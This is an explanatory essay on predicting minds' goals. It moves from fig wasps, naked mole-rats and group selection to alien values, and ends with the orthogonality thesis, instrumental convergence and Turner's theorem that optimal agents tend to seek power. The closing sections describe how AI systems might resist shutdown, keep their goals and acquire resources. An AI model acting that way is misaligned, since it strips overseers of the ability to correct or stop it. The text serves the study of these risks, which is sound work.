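When a prediction fails, a biologist can always look for a missing fact about how the animal lives. For *Melittobia* the missing fact was real, since DNA tests confirmed who was related to whom. But *Melittobia* is weaker evidence for the method than the many fig wasps whose young nobody had counted in 1967, because explaining a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one.

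### A mammal that lives like a termite

While Hamilton predicted how much of a familiar thing an animal would produce, the American zoologist Richard Alexander described a kind of animal that nobody knew existed.

In ants, termites and some bees and wasps, a queen breeds while sterile workers help raise her young. Biologists call such species eusocial, and in the early 1970s they knew of no eusocial vertebrate. A popular explanation relied on the genetics of ants, bees and wasps, which can make a female more closely related to her sisters than to her own young. *More Fun Than Fun: The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat* (Gadagkar, 2021) recounts that Alexander thought this explanation gave relatedness too much weight. He argued in 1974 that living conditions also mattered a great deal, especially a protected nest in which parents could turn their offspring into helpers. His critics replied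 that birds and mammals also care for their young, so some of them should have become eusocial. Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like.

*The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (Braude, 1997) lists twelve features that Alexander specified for a eusocial vertebrate. Alexander started from primitive termites, whose nests inside logs are safe, can be enlarged and have plenty of food nearby. Few logs could hold a large colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live underground, which suggested a mammal and probably a rodent. Grubs and small roots are too scattered to support a large group, so it would eat big roots and tubers. Plants are more likely to grow these where they have to survive a dry season, so it would live in tropics with wet and dry seasons. The soil would be hard clay, to keep out predators that dig.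 This pointed to the open woodland or scrub of Africa. Its main enemy would be something like a snake, which can enter a burrow but can be stopped by one or a few brave defenders.

Alexander presented this description in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At his lecture in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent from East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis had studied the animal's ecology and physiology, but its social system was still unknown. She and others later confirmed that it is eusocial. *Morphological castes in a vertebrate* (O'Riain, Jarvis and colleagues, 2000) reports that a female's lower spine lengthens after she begins to breed, so queens and helpers differ in body as well as behaviour.

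The twelve features Alexander predicted largely follow from one another, so they do not count as twelve independent successes. Vaughan recognised the animal because zoologists already knew where it lived and what it ate, and its social system was the only major feature still to be discovered. Alexander also described what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one had evolved, without claiming that one had, and Braude reports no probability and no list of candidate species. If nobody had recognised the animal, we would probably not count the lectures as a failed prediction. Braude was writing two decades later, to answer critics who claimed that evolutionary biology predicts nothing, and he cites no printed version of the list from the time. At least one of the conditions may also be unnecessary, since the Damaraland mole-rat, which many biologists also consider eusocial, lives in sandy soil.

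I think the prediction is still impressive, because most zoologists would have thought a mammal with a queen and workers very unlikely. Mammals lack the genetics of ants and bees, so anyone who thought those genetics essential had no reason to look for such a mammal. Alexander's reasoning picked out a small minority of the world's mammals, and one of them turned out to have the social system he sought.

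### The supposed restraint of animals

This reasoning can fail when someone misjudges whose reproduction matters. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals restrain their breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. He reasoned that groups that bred without restraint would starve and groups that held back would replace them. He suggested that gatherings such as flocks of starlings at dusk help animals judge how crowded they are.

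In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George Williams argued against the idea that animals limit their breeding for the good of their group. In a group of restrained animals, one that bred freely would leave more young than its neighbours, and its descendants would usually take over long before the group starved. Groups die out and found new groups much less often than individuals die and reproduce, so selection between groups is usually weaker than selection between individuals. The ornithologist David Lack had argued that birds tend to lay the number of eggs from which they can raise the most chicks, so a bird that lays fewer eggs than it could may simply be unable to feed a larger brood, rather than holding back for the group.

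Hamilton's example of two mothers laying eggs on one host illustrates the conflict. We can again measure each mother's success by her daughters plus the females her sons fertilise, this time per egg.

| What the two mothers lay | First mother's success | Second mother's success |
|---|---|---|
| Both lay hardly any sons | 2 | 2 |
| The first lays 25% sons, the second hardly any | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both lay 25% sons | 1.5 | 1.5 |
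| Both lay 50% sons | 1 | 1 |

If both mothers lay 25% sons, neither can gain by changing. The pair does best if both lay hardly any sons, and Hamilton remarked that a "group-selectionist" should favour this solution. But either mother could then gain by laying more sons, so the arrangement would not last.

The outcome is still better for the pair than equal numbers of sons and daughters would be. Williams had suggested using sex ratios to test for selection between groups, which should produce an excess of females, and he thought the evidence showed none. A year later, Hamilton listed more than twenty species of insects and mites with such an excess. Some biologists now describe his model as selection between groups, since hosts with more daughters send out more mothers. The predicted share of sons is the same under either description. Either way, somebody has to calculate how strong each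 pressure is, and Wynne-Edwards had not shown that the benefit to the group was large enough.

Strong selection between groups can change animals quickly, as the biologist Michael Wade showed in the 1970s with laboratory populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each population. In one set, he started the next round from the populations with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most. In a third set he did not select between populations. The sets differed markedly within three or four rounds. After nine rounds, the unselected populations had fallen from over 200 adults to about 50, and those selected for low numbers were smaller still.

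Wade had therefore created the kind of pressure that Wynne-Edwards imagined. The beetles responded by having smaller families, but they also changed in other ways, and their numbers fell partly because they ate more of one another's young.

Yudkowsky has used this episode to warn that when we ask how evolution will solve a problem, we tend to look first for solutions we find appealing. People who wonder how a group might limit its numbers, for example, are likely to think of birth control before they think of animals eating one another's young. Wynne-Edwards had gathered a great many observations, and we can't know how far such a preference influenced him. But anyone making a prediction can guard against the error by listing the unpleasant solutions too, and asking which of them would benefit the individual. Cannibalism does well by that test, because a beetle that eats another beetle's egg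 gets a meal and removes a future competitor of its own young.

### What selection favours and what the animal wants

We can correctly calculate what selection favours and still not know what the animal is after. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed mothers of five species with ether after one hour of egg-laying. Between 66% and 70% of their young were male, compared with 14% to 21% for mothers who laid for their whole lives. A mother who lays most of her sons first will have a larger share of sons whenever other wasps keep her from laying all her eggs. She can come close to Hamilton's figure without counting her rivals or aiming at any particular share.

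Greeff and Kjellberg describe experiments on two fig wasp species in which mothers laid more sons when they shared a fig with a companion that could not produce young. The companion would have no sons to compete with theirs, so the mothers were responding to a cue that usually accompanies competition, not to competition itself. Mothers of another fig wasp species make a similar mistake in nature when they share a fig with wasps of a different species. *Melittobia* mothers probably judge whether they are among relatives by whether they have flown far. In the laboratory, they lay the same small share of sons with strangers as with their sisters.

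Much the same is true of humans. A liking for sweetness helped our ancestors choose ripe fruit and other foods rich in energy, and we inherited that liking rather than a wish for calories or descendants. Many people now choose diet soft drinks because they taste sweet but contain almost no energy. Cats, whose ancestors lived on meat, lack a working receptor for sweetness and are indifferent to sugar.

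Contraception shows that natural selection can give an animal goals other than reproduction. Selection favoured an interest in sex because sex led to children, but hundreds of millions of people now use contraception to have sex without having children. If reproduction were our final goal, we would expect people to have more children when they could afford to raise more. Instead, birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, in many of them to fewer than two children per woman.

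The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness, a distinction that some writers also apply to AI systems and the rewards used to train them. We inherit desires that led to reproduction in the past, and we keep acting on them even when they no longer do. Selection may eventually bring our desires closer to what leads to reproduction now. If people who strongly want children have more of them, and their children inherit the wish, it will become more common. But that would take many generations, and the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960.

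An observer who knew how our ancestors lived, but had never met a human, could reasonably have predicted that we would like sex and energy-rich food. To predict contraceptive pills and diet drinks, the observer would also have had to know that we want sex and the taste of such food for their own sake, and that we would learn to get them without having children or consuming the calories.

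## What can be inferred about extraterrestrials

An observer trying to predict human desires could have studied how our ancestors lived, but extraterrestrials have no known ancestors to study, and more than sixty years of listening for radio signals have produced no confirmed detection of them. Djorgovski (2026) remarks that almost all imagined aliens are based on life on Earth and on human history and psychology.

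An argument about real aliens should start from something that would be true on any planet, and each further assumption makes the argument's conclusion less likely. The safest starting assumption is that aliens, like us, have limited time and materials.

### Limits that every mind faces

The AI pioneer Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that aliens able to build spaceships would think enough like us to converse with us, if they wanted to.

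Minsky argued that an animal has to divide the world into objects that stay much the same while other things change. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion possible combinations of them, so an animal that took in every scene whole would never see the same thing twice and could never learn from experience. He argued that it also has to break hard problems into easier ones to solve them in a reasonable time, which means having goals and subgoals. He could think of no other method as simple and powerful.

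His other argument is that some ideas have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the simplest Turing machines, which are computer programs that read and write symbols according to a short list of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Anyone searching through simple procedures would therefore find ordinary counting long before any alternative to it. Changing the rules of arithmetic doesn't produce a usable alternative either. If we declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals zero and 4 plus 5 equals 3, so we couldn't use the numbers to keep track of food.

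This is decent evidence that aliens who calculate will know our arithmetic. Which programs are simplest depends on the format they are written in, as with any measure of simplicity, but programs that count are short in every format that programmers commonly use. Minsky only suspected that the concepts of object, cause and goal are equally isolated. He called his arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might hold only for beings still concerned with survival, communication and control of their surroundings.

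Even if he was right about everything, we would learn only that aliens have goals, not which ones. Aliens with different goals could use the same arithmetic, just as a hospital and a casino do in their accounts.

The philosopher Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, expected far less common ground. He argued that what a species discovers depends on the questions it asks, which depend on its senses, its surroundings and what it finds useful, so aliens need not arrive at our science just because they live in the same universe. Jellyfish-like creatures in a sea with few solid objects might compare amounts without ever counting. Intelligent moles might never study light, and intelligent porpoises might know a great deal about flowing water but nothing about crystals. According to Rescher's *Extraterrestrial Science*, we must presume that alien science would be as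 inaccessible to us as the science of our own remote future.

Minsky and Rescher were partly discussing different creatures. Minsky took intelligence to mean the ability to solve problems like building spaceships, and it is hard to see how jellyfish that never count could do that. But much of Rescher's argument still holds, because a species can be good at arithmetic and still care about things that would never occur to us.

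Rescher defined science by its aims of explaining, predicting and controlling nature, so any alien scientists would by definition share those aims with us. But technologically advanced aliens might not have scientists. In *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner doubt that such aliens must want to understand the universe, since on Earth technology came long before science. People brewed beer and smelted iron for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry.

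Very few assumptions are therefore needed to conclude that aliens able to solve hard problems will have goals and ration their resources. But this conclusion leaves their final goals almost completely open.

### What natural selection adds

A stronger assumption is that aliens evolved. Natural selection happens wherever things copy themselves, the copies differ in ways they pass on, and some of those differences lead to more copies. It does not need DNA, carbon or a planet like ours. It is the only known way for complicated, apparently purposeful bodies to arise without a designer, and a designer would presumably have evolved or been designed by something that had.

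Natural selection also limits the ways complex bodies can evolve. Parts that can reproduce separately tend to compete, so a body with specialised parts needs something to prevent this competition. A cell in a woman's hand carries the same genes as the cells that produce her eggs, because her whole body grew from a single cell. Those genes can therefore reach the next generation even though the hand cell leaves no descendants. On Earth, genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies and insects into colonies, each time under conditions that nearly eliminated conflict between the parts. Complex aliens should therefore consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that keeps the parts from competing.

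This prediction affects whose goals we should ask about. An alien visitor might be an animal with its own aims, or it might belong to a colony and have no more independent aims than a liver cell. Some planets might have societies made up of smaller societies, each specialising in a different task. We cannot infer what the goals are just from knowing which unit has them.

To get closer to actual goals, researchers ask what problems any evolved animal would face. *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), by the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, covers movement, communication and social life, while *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Todd and Miller, 2017) covers search, aversion and signalling. Todd and Miller argue that evolution may reuse the mechanisms that solve an animal's everyday problems for more abstract thinking, which would then keep traces of its origins.

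Food often comes in clumps, so an animal that has just found some benefits from searching nearby and moving on when it stops finding any. A species that evolved this habit might later search its memory, or the sky, in the same way. An animal vulnerable to parasites benefits from avoiding whatever carries them, and its intelligent descendants might find visitors from another planet disgusting. Indiana University's *Stellar Science* notes that Todd and Miller assume alien biology is roughly like ours. Clumped food and parasites may well be common on other planets, but nobody has been able to check this.

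Small differences in a species' past could also produce very different attitudes. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow gives the example of a species that became intelligent while fighting a rival species rather than other bands of its own kind. It might evolve an automatic hostility to all other intelligent species and consider peace with aliens insane. It might even listen for radio signals to find enemies. An observer would have to know whom the species' ancestors fought to predict this.

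Selection gives us little reason to expect kindness either. In a 2020 dialogue on the website Centauri Dreams, the science writer Keith Cooper considers two ways it produces helpful behaviour. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, but aliens are not our relatives. Animals also help those who may return the favour, but a reply to an interstellar message could take centuries or millennia, if one came at all. Neither point is a reason to expect hostility. Aliens might still have inherited a general desire to help others that extends to us, just as humans give money to people they will never meet.

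Extraterrestrial visitors may be machines rather than evolved organisms. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, has argued that the dominant form of life in the universe is probably no longer biological (Gizmodo, *What to Expect From Aliens When We Make First Contact*). To predict the goals of such machines, we would have to know what their makers wanted to build and whether they succeeded.

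A prediction such as "aliens will find us disgusting" depends on at least four assumptions: that the aliens evolved, that parasites threatened their ancestors, that those ancestors evolved something like disgust in response, and that machines with other goals have not replaced the aliens.

### Does evolution repeat itself?

We can predict alien life more confidently if evolution on Earth tends to produce the same traits repeatedly. Eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times on Earth. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks such convergence is everywhere, because only a tiny fraction of the possible forms of life would work. Gizmodo reports that he expects biological aliens to resemble humans, with limbs, heads and intelligence. Stephen Jay Gould argued instead in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we replayed the history of life from an early point, small accidents would send it in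 a different direction, and almost certainly nothing like humans would appear.

The history of technology supports Gould's view better than the evolution of eyes does. Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* notes that only one lineage has produced a technological civilisation, out of the millions that have existed since complex life appeared some 600 million years ago. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first species to build such a civilisation will always find itself alone and may well prevent others from following. But it still counts against the idea that such civilisations appear quickly and often.

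Conway Morris's evidence has a different weakness, because the 40 origins of the eye were not independent of one another. Mice and flies use closely related versions of the same gene to start building their very different eyes. When biologists switched on the mouse version in other parts of a fly's body, extra fly eyes grew there. Both animals had inherited some of the genes for building eyes from a common ancestor. The philosopher Russell Powell, in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), argues that convergence is much weaker evidence about other planets when it depends on such shared inheritance. All lineages on Earth also share a chemistry, an atmosphere and a history of mass extinctions.

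A formula that statisticians use for correlated observations shows how much this matters. Suppose we look at n lineages to see whether each has evolved some trait. Let ρ be the correlation between lineages on the same planet, from 0 if sharing a planet makes no difference to 1 if it settles everything. For estimating how common the trait is across planets, our n lineages are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

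independent ones.

| Lineages on one planet | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

No matter how many lineages we study, they can't provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent lineages would, where ρ is the correlation between lineages on the same planet. Nobody can measure ρ without a second planet to compare.

Octopuses are among the more informative cases because their ancestors split from ours long before either line evolved large brains. They became clever with little social life, which counts against the idea that intelligence always needs society. David Gire and Dominic Sivitilli, who study octopuses, speculate that a technological species could manage with very little social understanding, and that its members might have no sense of self or other. But octopuses have no technology, and Universe Today's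 *Alien Minds Part III* suggests that their limited social life may limit their intelligence.

### Arguing from human history

Stephen Hawking, quoted in Gizmodo, warned that a visit from aliens would turn out for us much as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. In *Imagined Life*, James Trefil and Michael Summers similarly infer from human history, and from the disappearance of more than 20 other hominid species, that aliens will probably be no gentler than we are. Cooper objects that humans are a sample of one and may not be typical. He suggests that only species that cooperated might survive on a harsher planet.

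One observation is still worth something, and a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose we begin by treating every possible share of technological species that mistreat weaker societies, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If we then observe n species and s of them do so, the probability that the next one will is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that an alien species would mistreat a weaker society is 1/2 before any observations. Humans are one species, and we have mistreated weaker societies, so it rises to 2/3. Counting ten conquests as ten independent cases would give 11/12, or about 92%, but all the conquerors were human. We shouldn't rely on the exact figure of 2/3, because the starting value of 1/2 comes from the principle of indifference. Still, the comparison shows how much stronger the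 Columbus analogy seems when one species is counted many times.

Hawking's analogy is also better evidence that contact could go badly than that aliens would want to harm us. Europeans unintentionally brought diseases that killed a great many Native Americans, so even friendly visitors could have done terrible harm.

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought such analogies inappropriate. According to Gizmodo's summary, he argued that a civilisation that had lasted long enough to colonise much of the galaxy would be the least likely to act like a colonial empire, that a stronger species would have put down any quarrelsome one, and that advanced aliens would have no reason to fear us. But in the dialogue on Centauri Dreams, Cooper points out that a species can be at peace with itself and malevolent towards everyone else, or can keep the peace at home through dictatorship. The stronger species might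 also put down its rivals because it is quarrelsome itself.

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has criticised the use of human history in these debates, because people can choose an episode that suits their conclusion and simplify it. Whatever aliens are like, pessimists can cite Columbus and optimists can cite the Renaissance. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, finds that his audiences usually expect contact to bring something like another Renaissance.

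### Which aliens would we meet?

Even without knowing what a typical alien wants, we might be able to predict something about the aliens who reach us. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), for example, the economist Robin Hanson argued that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

Suppose stars are ten light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. Some colonists stay at each star for 100 years before launching more ships, and others stay for 900. After 10,000 years, the first group has spread 500 light years from home and the second only 100, so everyone more than 100 light years out belongs to the first group. If colonists pass on their habits, those at the frontier will tend to spend each star's resources on getting to the next one, even if most of their civilisation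 would rather conserve those resources.

The same effect applies between civilisations. The volume a civilisation fills grows with the cube of its speed, so one that spreads ten times as fast fills a thousand times as much space. Here is the result for 1,000 civilisations that start at the same time and do not impede each other.

| Civilisations | Speed of expansion | Share of all settled space |
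|---|---|---|
| 990 | Stay at home | Almost none |
| 9 | 1% of the speed of light | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10% of the speed of light | 99.1% |

In this example, 99% of civilisations want to stay home, but a traveller who landed somewhere in settled space would almost certainly meet the one that spreads fastest.

Hanson's argument assumes that somebody settles other stars, that colonists or civilisations differ in how fast they expand, that these differences persist, and that nothing stops the fastest. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum have argued that rapid growth across the galaxy may be unsustainable, in which case the fastest expanders might also be the first to collapse. But Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg point out that a civilisation's general agreement to stay at home may not prevent expansion, because a single dissenting group could leave once travel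 took few resources. If colonists were machines that copied their goals perfectly, selection could not change those goals as they spread, though it would still operate between civilisations.

Even if every assumption holds, we could predict little beyond behaviour at the frontier. One fleet might expand to spread a religion, another to have more descendants, and a third because its long-dead builders ordered it to. All three could travel equally fast, since expansion serves many goals, but they would treat the inhabitants of the next planet very differently. We also couldn't predict what happens behind the frontier, where groups that use fewer resources may take over once the fast ones have moved on. We could infer that anyone who arrives here probably lacks certain goals, such as a strong wish to leave other stars untouched.

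Searching for radio signals is also more likely to find aliens with certain goals. Cooper doubts that many civilisations would pay for a powerful transmitter, and mentions two exceptions: missionaries who want to convert us, and a dying species that wants to be remembered. He is probably right that most civilisations would not have such motives. But if only these exceptions transmit, missionaries could be common among the aliens we hear from even if they are rare overall.

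### Estimating what aliens value

Several writers have tried to estimate alien values directly because some decisions seem to depend on them. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler argues that if humanity died out, aliens might eventually colonise this part of the universe instead. In that case, how bad our extinction would be depends partly on whether they would use it better or worse than we would.

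Buhler thinks researchers can make progress on inferring what aliens value. He finds alien values no harder to think about than how fast aliens would spread, which Hanson and others have modelled, and he takes existing work on alien evolution as evidence that researchers can learn about aliens. Neither argument is very strong. Models of expansion rely heavily on distances and the speed of light, which astronomers can measure, and require only one assumption about what aliens want, which is whether they expand. The work on alien evolution shows that researchers can make predictions, but nobody has yet tested those predictions against observations of aliens.

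A commenter replied that the question has little practical importance. Buhler mainly has in mind encounters between a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) descended from humanity and one descended from aliens, and ours would be better than we are at estimating what aliens value. But a future superintelligence can't help with decisions that people have to make sooner, such as how much to spend on preventing extinction. The same commenter noticed how much opinion has changed. In the 1970s, enthusiasts tended to imagine wise aliens who would correspond with us, while many people in Buhler's circle now expect aggressively expanding superintelligences, though no observation of aliens caused the change.

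Caspar Oesterheld considered alien values in a 2017 paper on cooperation across the multiverse. If the universe is large enough, it contains civilisations that we will never contact, some of which reason much as we do. A person who chooses to promote their values as well as her own then has evidence that they will do the same, and everyone may end up better off. To do this, she needs to know what they value. His question is narrower than Buhler's because it concerns only civilisations that would cooperate, and only what they want to happen far from themselves. That makes humans a slightly less arbitrary model, since these civilisations must share some of our reasoning. But they could still value quite different things, and the less their reasoning resembles ours, the weaker the case for cooperating.

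The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host" needs the most assumptions. He uses the term for whatever being or group of beings has preferences that dominate on the scale of the whole cosmos. Its members might be advanced aliens, the operators of a simulation that we live in, or gods. Bostrom suggests that we, and any superintelligence we build, should respect the host's norms. For this to guide anyone's actions, all of the following have to be true:

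1. Advanced civilisations are rational in some sense that we would recognise.
2. They exist.
3. At least some of them can coordinate across cosmic distances.
4. They have stable preferences about what happens on that scale.
5. Some of those preferences give us moral or practical reasons to comply.
6. A superintelligence could discover what the preferences are.

If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26%. Some steps look less than 80% likely. Messages between distant civilisations would take thousands of years or more, which makes agreements hard to negotiate and harder to enforce. Civilisations might also be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Bostrom acknowledges that members of the host might pursue conflicting goals.

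Bostrom recommends humility towards the cosmic host, but someone choosing between two actions would need to know what the host prefers. There is a case that civilisations would favour cooperation and avoid irreversible destruction, but it applies mainly to those that already reason carefully and want to cooperate. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at finding such norms. It might see implications that we have missed, but until life was detected elsewhere, it would have only one inhabited planet to learn from.

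## What follows from rationality and competence alone

Suppose we know that a mind reasons well, but not whether it evolved, who built it or what it has done. Some philosophers think good reasoning would eventually lead any such mind to the same final goals. Others think good reasoning is compatible with almost any final goal but makes a few instrumental goals very likely. If either view is right, we can predict something about the goals of aliens and future AI systems before we observe them.

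### Can an intelligent mind want anything?

People who count possible goals usually start from the orthogonality thesis, which comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that almost every point on it represents a possible mind. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which a mind can use to pursue any goal. A brilliant mind could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

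He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a mind could learn every fact, including any facts about right and wrong, and still have no desire to act on them. New facts can change what a mind wants as a means to something else. Someone who wants gin will stop wanting what is in her glass when she learns it is petrol, but she will still want gin.

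Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a stronger desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent mind might never acquire those beliefs. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, for example by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

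Philosophers disagree about whether people like this have any reason to do what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mentions a madman who ought to intend the means to his mad end on some theories, and presumably ought not to on others. A forecaster can leave that question open, because predicting which day the man will ask for at the dentist's doesn't require knowing whether he has any reason to choose it.

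*Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, and that people who could build an AI system as intelligent as a human, or a superintelligence, could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals. These claims don't make any particular goal likely. Bostrom suggests predicting an AI system's goals from what its designers intend, if they are competent, or from a particular person's goals, if the designers copied that person's brain. Both methods require more information than how intelligent the system is.

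### Would enough knowledge make minds agree?

The opposing view is that intelligent minds will converge on the same values. In *What might superintelligences value?*, the philosopher Tim Mulgan attributes this view to followers of Immanuel Kant. He says they think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, that learning more should change what we want, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately agree.

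A reader objected that Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, rational minds might share rules about how to act but want quite different things. Shared rules would still help a forecaster. If every rational mind refused to deceive others, for example, we could rule out much behaviour without knowing what any of them wanted.

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Even if they are right, minds would converge only if they discovered these facts and were motivated by them strongly enough to give up whatever they wanted before. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large part of Bostrom's graph represents minds that could not exist. Bostrom answers that fully understanding such truths might take some faculty other than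 skill at planning, and that a mind without that faculty could still be extremely competent.

The two sides disagree about whether whatever makes a mind good at getting what it wants will also change its final goals once it knows enough. Chess programs have become far stronger than Kasparov without acquiring any goal beyond winning at chess. This is evidence that narrow skills don't change final goals, but a Kantian can reply that chess programs lack knowledge of the world. Mulgan accepts that a machine might be very good at manipulating its surroundings without having conscious goals or values, and he would not expect such a machine to converge on the values of other minds.

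Mulgan describes one way that the goals of minds that do understand the world could converge. Knowledge helps with almost any goal, so rational agents will seek it. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might transform their desires. An AI system able to reprogram itself could change more thoroughly than a person could. Mulgan claims only that we can't exclude this possibility until we understand the universe ourselves. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that superintelligences will keep their original goals, but it gives us no reason to think that convergence is likely.

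If Hume was right, two superintelligences with different origins could learn everything and still want different things, so we would have to study each one's origins to predict its goals. If values converge, the two would agree, and we could in principle predict their goals by working out what is really worth wanting. But humans have argued about that for thousands of years without settling it, so we could be much more confident that the superintelligences would agree than about what they would agree on. Mulgan warns against assuming they would agree to look after us. They might discover a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and a system carefully designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside.

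### Goals that help with almost anything

Predicting instrumental goals looks easier. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Among other things, such systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

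Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps most people pursue their other goals by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. He instead proposes the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists five such subgoals and gives exceptions to most of them.

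| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to exist | A mind that is still around can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will pursue those goals only if it still has them | Others will make a deal only if it adopts the goal of keeping its word |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It already has reliable expert advice |
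| Better technology | It can do more with the same materials | The technology costs more to develop than it would save |
| Gaining resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Equally powerful rivals already hold them |

The sea squirt larva is an extreme exception to the third row. It swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

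Bostrom argues that even a mind with a modest goal could seek many resources. An agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could still gain from checking that there really were 32, and then from checking again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before. But if the agent could acquire more resources without giving up anything it cared about, and it had nothing better to do, it would keep acquiring them to run more checks.

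There is some evidence that agents with different goals come to behave alike. In Atari games, avoiding death helps both an agent whose goal is to complete the game and one rewarded for satisfying curiosity. Even where the instrumental convergence thesis is true, Bostrom expects it to support only coarse predictions. We couldn't foresee how a superintelligence would pursue its instrumental goals, just as we can't foresee Kasparov's moves.

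### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves mathematically that something like this is true of agents that always choose the best action for their goals. Suppose an agent has two moves. The first shuts it down, and the second takes it to a junction where it can choose any of three other endings. If each of the four endings is equally likely to be its favourite, it will go to the junction in three cases out of four.

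The theorem itself doesn't assume any particular probabilities. We can start with any scores for the four endings and shuffle them. The scores 10, 6, 3 and 0, for example, can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and an ending beyond the junction gets it in the other 18. The general proof pairs each goal that favours shutdown with one that favours going to the junction, by swapping shutdown's score with that of an ending beyond the junction. Going to the junction is therefore the best move for at least half of the shuffles.

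Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a position as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose we draw each ending's score at random between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent has only one possible ending, which scores 1/2 on average. An agent at the junction has more power because it can choose the best of three endings, which scores 3/4 on average.

The theorem applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player is caught, only the "game over" screen is left, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore best for most goals a player might have, even though most of those goals have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

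The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of situations and agents that never make a mistake. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, and Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. The agent must also care about the future. An agent that cared only about its next step would ignore the three endings beyond the junction and be as likely to prefer shutdown as the junction.

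Prediction depends most on the assumption about how likely each goal is. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" goals favour keeping options open, they count every shuffle equally. They admit that some may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal. If developers made shutdown the favourite ending of 90% of their systems, only 10% would go to the junction, although the count of shuffles would still be 18 to 6.

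Like Trapaucius's list of percentages, the count also depends on how we divide the options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a place he calls Dreamland. Suppose that instead of shutting down, our agent can enter a network of harmless states, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the network. If there are nine such states and three other endings, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it enters Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve.

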